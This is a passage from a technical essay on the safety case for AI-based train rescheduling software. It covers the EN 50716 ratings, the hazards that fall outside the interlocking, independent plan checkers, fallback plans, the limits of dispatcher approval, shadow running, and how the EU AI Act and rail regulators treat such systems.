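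CENELEC rates AI and machine learning "not recommended" for the software architecture of functions at SIL 1 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. A supplier can still use a trained model if it documents its reasons, and the assessor may accept them.

An annex to EN 50716 describes four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

- The training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
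- Engineers cannot inspect the structure of a trained model, so they do not know how much of its behaviour their tests have covered.
- It is hard to confirm that the model has learned the intended function.
- A tiny change in the input can completely change the output, partly because the model relies on correlations instead of causes.

All four problems affect a trained rescheduler. A model trained on cases with one closed platform may behave oddly when two close at once, and a good average result in simulation would not reveal this. An optimiser has fewer of these problems because engineers write its rules and can trace each one to a requirement.

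CENELEC released a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, for comment in April 2026 and plans to publish the amendment in April 2027. It adds no new requirements, and CENELEC left the ratings unchanged because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical railway systems are still at an early stage. The draft mainly clarifies that the ratings concern software that runs during operation, not tools that help engineers write code or tests. They would therefore apply to a language model that works out a new train order, but not to one that drafts test cases.

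### The argument from the interlocking

These rules give suppliers a strong reason to keep trained models out of any function that needs a SIL. The interlocking appears to make this possible, because it already has the highest SIL and checks every route request, including any from a neural network.

The conclusion is familiar in the industry. Bickell's *Automation in railway control* discussed the plans for automatic driving on Thameslink and argued that the main risk was commercial, because wrong decisions by a driver or signaller would at worst stop the service.

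This is a good argument where the hazard is a collision between trains on normally signalled track. Engineers can also correct a poor scheduling rule without reopening the safety case for the interlocking. But the argument depends on the interlocking's data being right. Bickell describes a signal at Milton Keynes in 2008 that briefly turned green although the driver could see a train in the section ahead. Some data was missing, and the designer, the checker and the tester had all failed to notice. A rescheduler that looks for unusual routes may request a combination that nobody has used for years and expose a similar error.

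A plan can also affect how often trains approach red signals. If drivers pass one in every 50,000 red signals they approach, a new rescheduler that causes 100 more of these approaches a day would lead to about three more passed signals every four years. Automatic train protection would stop most of these trains where it is fitted, but the safety case has to cover the lines and trains without it.

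### Hazards outside the interlocking

A standstill can itself be dangerous. In March 2018, passengers on trains stranded near Lewisham in south London climbed down onto tracks that were still electrically live and open to traffic. A rescheduler that holds trains between stations to reduce total delay makes this more likely. One that keeps sending trains into a station with a blocked exit could overcrowd the platforms. The interlocking has no information about how many people are waiting or for how long.

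Manual working after a track-circuit failure is another gap. If the signaller needs five minutes to talk each driver through the section, a plan that sends 12 trains an hour that way would take up all of the signaller's time, while a plan that sends four would leave 40 minutes an hour for other work. The choice between these plans affects safety, because one mistaken instruction can derail a train. The interlocking would not block either plan, because neither requires an unsafe route.

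The Japanese worksite incident showed that track workers are also at risk, because the interlocking may have no record of a promise made by telephone to keep trains away. According to AAR, American dispatchers both decide the order of trains and allow workers to occupy the track. If the railway blocks the track in the signalling system before the dispatcher gives permission, no later plan can override the promise.

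Showing a dispatcher too many proposals is also a hazard, because the dispatcher may have to take an emergency call while answering them. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how many proposals appear at once, but the rescheduler then needs a sensible way to handle the proposals it doesn't show.

### The official response to Motts Lane

Level crossings are the best-documented case. After the accident, RAIB made four recommendations, which the rail regulator, ORR, followed up. O'Doherty (2014) explains in *RAIB Report* that Network Rail set out to find automatic crossings with excessive warning times, including those caused by local signalling practices. It first expected to settle its action plans by June 2014, then moved completion to December 2015. Part of the difficulty was measuring the warning times, because only some crossings had recorders and staff had to watch the others or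 use cameras.

Network Rail also had to decide how long a red light should last. Its specialists found no research on how long pedestrians will wait. Studies of motorists suggested a limit of 90 seconds, which the specialists considered reasonable for pedestrians. They proposed to test it further, if they could get the money, with surveys at 20 or more crossings where people were known to ignore red lights.

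ORR closed the recommendation on ARS in April 2017. Stewart (2017), in *RAIB Report*, records that Network Rail had reviewed its design processes and found them robust. The company blamed poor integration between systems, concluded that engineers who followed the written requirements would not have caused the problem, and briefed its project engineers.

The briefing was a modest response to a fault caused by two systems each adding a delay, because it helps only the engineers who read and remember it. If the railway required the whole system to meet a maximum closure time, testers could measure whether it did, and the requirement would also apply to any rescheduler that later replaced ARS.

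### A checker between the plan and the signals

A separate program between the rescheduler and the route-setting software can enforce such a requirement. EN 50716 calls this kind of monitor a "safety bag". It runs on an independent computer, follows a different specification, and checks only whether an action is safe, leaving the quality of the plan to the main program. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) also covers the use of ordinary safety functions to protect equipment controlled by AI.

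*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a railway system in which a trained model recognises signs in camera images and a small, deterministic program checks the result with conventional image processing. A timetable should be easier to check than a photograph, because it is a list of trains, routes and times. A timetable checker can calculate whether a plan keeps a crossing closed for more than 90 seconds, stops a long train at a short platform or leads to deadlock.

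A checker can do its job only if its data is right. If it reads the rescheduler's own list of closures, it will miss any closure missing from that list, just as the screen check on the Cambrian line failed together with the data it was supposed to check. Reading blocked track directly from the signalling system would be better. The checker also needs an accurate forecast. If station stops often last 20 seconds longer than planned, a plan with an 85-second closure leaves too little margin.

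When the checker rejects a plan, the railway needs another one. EN 50716 describes a "recovery block", in which several programs for the same task run in turn until one produces a result that passes the test. The first could be an optimiser and the second a simple rule that keeps trains in timetable order.

The last valid plan is out of date by the time the system returns to it, because trains have moved since the software made it. It may schedule a train to wait at a station the train has already left. CENELEC rates the general technique of returning to an earlier state "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4, and notes that the system has to compensate for everything that has changed in the meantime. An old plan therefore has to pass the checker again before anyone uses it.

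The railway can also restrict where the rescheduler works, for example by excluding areas with a failed track circuit, manual working or an unconfirmed closure. These limits are useful, but they return control to staff in the hardest periods, so the safety case has to show that staff can take over. The railway also has to update the safety case when operating conditions or data change. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), which concerns driverless trains, treats doing this automatically as an open problem.

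### One hazard from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, trains approach a level crossing at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second. They trigger the crossing's red light 1,000 metres away, which gives a 40-second warning. A signal 500 metres before the crossing protects a junction on the far side. If the rescheduler holds a train at that signal, the light stays red while people wait. The hazard is a plan that keeps the light red for more than 90 seconds.

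Suppose the railway will accept one death from this cause in 10,000 years at this crossing. On average, one person is waiting during each long closure. One in four people in that position crosses on red, and a train hits one in 10,000 of those who do. Each long closure then causes 1/40,000 of a death on average, so the railway can tolerate four a year:

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/40,000) = 4.

That is about one every 2,200 hours, which is well within Basic Integrity. The hazard still matters despite the low grade, because a programming error could repeat. If it caused a long closure for two trains every hour, it would use up the year's allowance in two hours.

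The safety requirement is that the software must not let a train pass the previous signal, 3,000 metres from the crossing, unless its route is clear through the junction. A train can wait at that signal without closing the crossing. Its driver needs a warning 1,500 metres earlier to stop comfortably, so the decision has to take effect before the train is 4,500 metres from the crossing. The steps before that deadline take a minute:

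| Step | Time allowed | Starts before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Rescheduler reads positions and computes a plan | 33 s | 60 s |
| Dispatcher can reject or change it | 15 s | 27 s |
| Checker tests the final version | 2 s | 12 s |
| Interlocking sets the route and clears the signals | 10 s | 10 s |

The checker runs after the dispatcher so that it also tests the dispatcher's changes. The rescheduler has to read the train's position while the train is at least 6,000 metres from the crossing. An optimiser that needs 60 seconds would have to start earlier and rely on an older forecast.

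If the rescheduler has not produced a plan by 27 seconds before the deadline, the software sends the last valid plan to the checker. If that plan passes, the train follows it. If it fails, or if the checker does not respond, the software requests no route, so the train stops at the signal 3,000 metres from the crossing and the crossing stays open to the public.

The time a train spends stopped also needs a limit, because passengers may be on board and other trains may be behind it. For example, the software could alert the signaller after two minutes, and the signaller could then set the route by hand. The safety case has to show that the signaller could do this for every affected train if the rescheduler failed during the busiest hour.

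The remaining risk is that a track circuit may fail after the train has passed the signal, which could force the train to wait within the crossing's warning area. Checking the plan would not prevent this, because the plan was correct when the software made it. The railway has to treat this failure as a separate cause, estimate it separately, and perhaps provide a telephone at the crossing.

### How much credit human approval deserves

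The example gives the dispatcher 15 seconds, half the time assumed earlier for reading and checking a recommendation. The safety argument should therefore not rely on the dispatcher's check to detect long closures. The check may still be useful, because the dispatcher could know about a faulty train, but the railway cannot count on it.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to electronic functions, so a person cannot be assigned one. Any safety credit for human checking has to come from evidence of how often people miss the particular kind of error under realistic traffic and time pressure. None of the published rail experiments described here has measured this.

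Suppose the rescheduler proposes one long closure a week and there is no checker. To keep the number that get through to four a year, such a measurement would need to show that dispatchers miss no more than one in 13. If they missed one in five, about 10 a year would get through. If plans also took effect automatically when nobody answered, and dispatchers were too busy to look at half of them, the total would rise to about 31.

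A checker that missed one in 100 unsafe plans would let through about one every two years, even if the dispatcher caught none. When software can calculate a hazard, improving the checker is more worthwhile than asking people to approve plans faster.

Human judgement deserves more credit when the dispatcher has independent information and enough time to use it. If a closure is planned for next week, for example, a second person can telephone the track crew. Human judgement deserves less credit when the dispatcher must supervise constantly. Bickell reports that reviewers at Lloyd's Register Rail, an engineering consultancy, believed people can stay attentive during passive monitoring for only about half an hour.

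### Shadow running and staged introduction

In shadow running, the rescheduler computes plans from live data while staff control the trains without using those plans. This lets the railway count, without risk to passengers, how many plans would have broken a safety rule.

The amount of shadow running needed depends on the target failure rate. If long closures occurred at random four times a year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in nine months. Nine months without one is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below four a year. For a target of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the boundary of SIL 1, the same test would take 34 years on a single installation. Shadow running can therefore support modest claims, but not those railways make for interlockings.

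Updates make it harder to collect this evidence. A supplier that retrained its model every month would never have nine months of experience with one version. It would need to show that the new version behaves like the old one in the ways that matter, or rely on a checker that stays the same.

Shadow running also misses the consequences of the software's own decisions. If staff send train A first when the rescheduler would have sent train B, the situation that would have followed from sending train B never arises. To observe those consequences in service, the railway eventually has to let the software control some operations.

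The Lloyd's Register reviewers recommended starting with a system that people can control manually, then automating routine tasks, adding decision support, and automating decisions only where the advice has proved highly reliable. They warned that operators will ignore or turn off automation introduced too early. EN 50716 also requires a way to return to the previous software release whenever engineers install a new one. A railway could begin with small timing changes in one area, where staff can easily return to manual control, before letting the software change train orders or platforms.

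### Rail and road in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats road and rail traffic control differently. Annex III of the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as a high-risk use. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, among other duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

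Rail traffic is not in that list but comes under the Act through Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delays the high-risk rules for these products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. But the rail interoperability directive is in a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rail rules on AI safety components. So not every AI rescheduler has to meet the full requirements by August 2028.

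An odd result of this difference is that a program that controls road traffic lights beside a level crossing may have to meet the Act's requirements directly, while one that decides how long trains keep the crossing closed may not.

In both cases, much depends on whether the program is a safety component, which the 2024 Act defines to include components whose failure would endanger people or property. A supplier that classifies its rescheduler as harmless because the interlocking blocks unsafe routes is making a legal argument as well as an engineering one. The hazards described above are reasons to examine that argument for each installation.

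### Regulators outside the AI Act

The EU Agency for Railways drafts the technical specifications that would apply AI requirements to the rail industry. In Britain, ORR enforces a general duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and railways still use the common safety method. Neither body appears to have published requirements specific to AI in train rescheduling. The existing duties apply anyway, so a British railway could not defend a dangerous plan by saying that no rule mentioned AI.

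The US Federal Railroad Administration does not appear to have specific requirements either. Its rules for computer-based signalling exempt existing dispatching systems and new installations of the same technology, but they cover any part of a dispatching system that performs safety-critical functions in a new train control system or affects that system's safety. American suppliers therefore have to answer much the same question as European ones about how a bad scheduling decision can affect the rest of the railway.

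China plans a more centralised approach. In October 2026, its National Railway Administration issued a five-year technology plan that includes a national system for evaluating the safety and assessing the risks of "AI + railway", National Business Daily (2026) reports. The plan also calls for railway-specific AI models that can forecast accurately and make decisions. The newspaper's summary gives no test methods, pass marks or starting date. A national test centre could give every supplier the same difficult cases, including missing closures and late answers, but each railway would still have to check how the software worked with its own crossings, signalling and staff.
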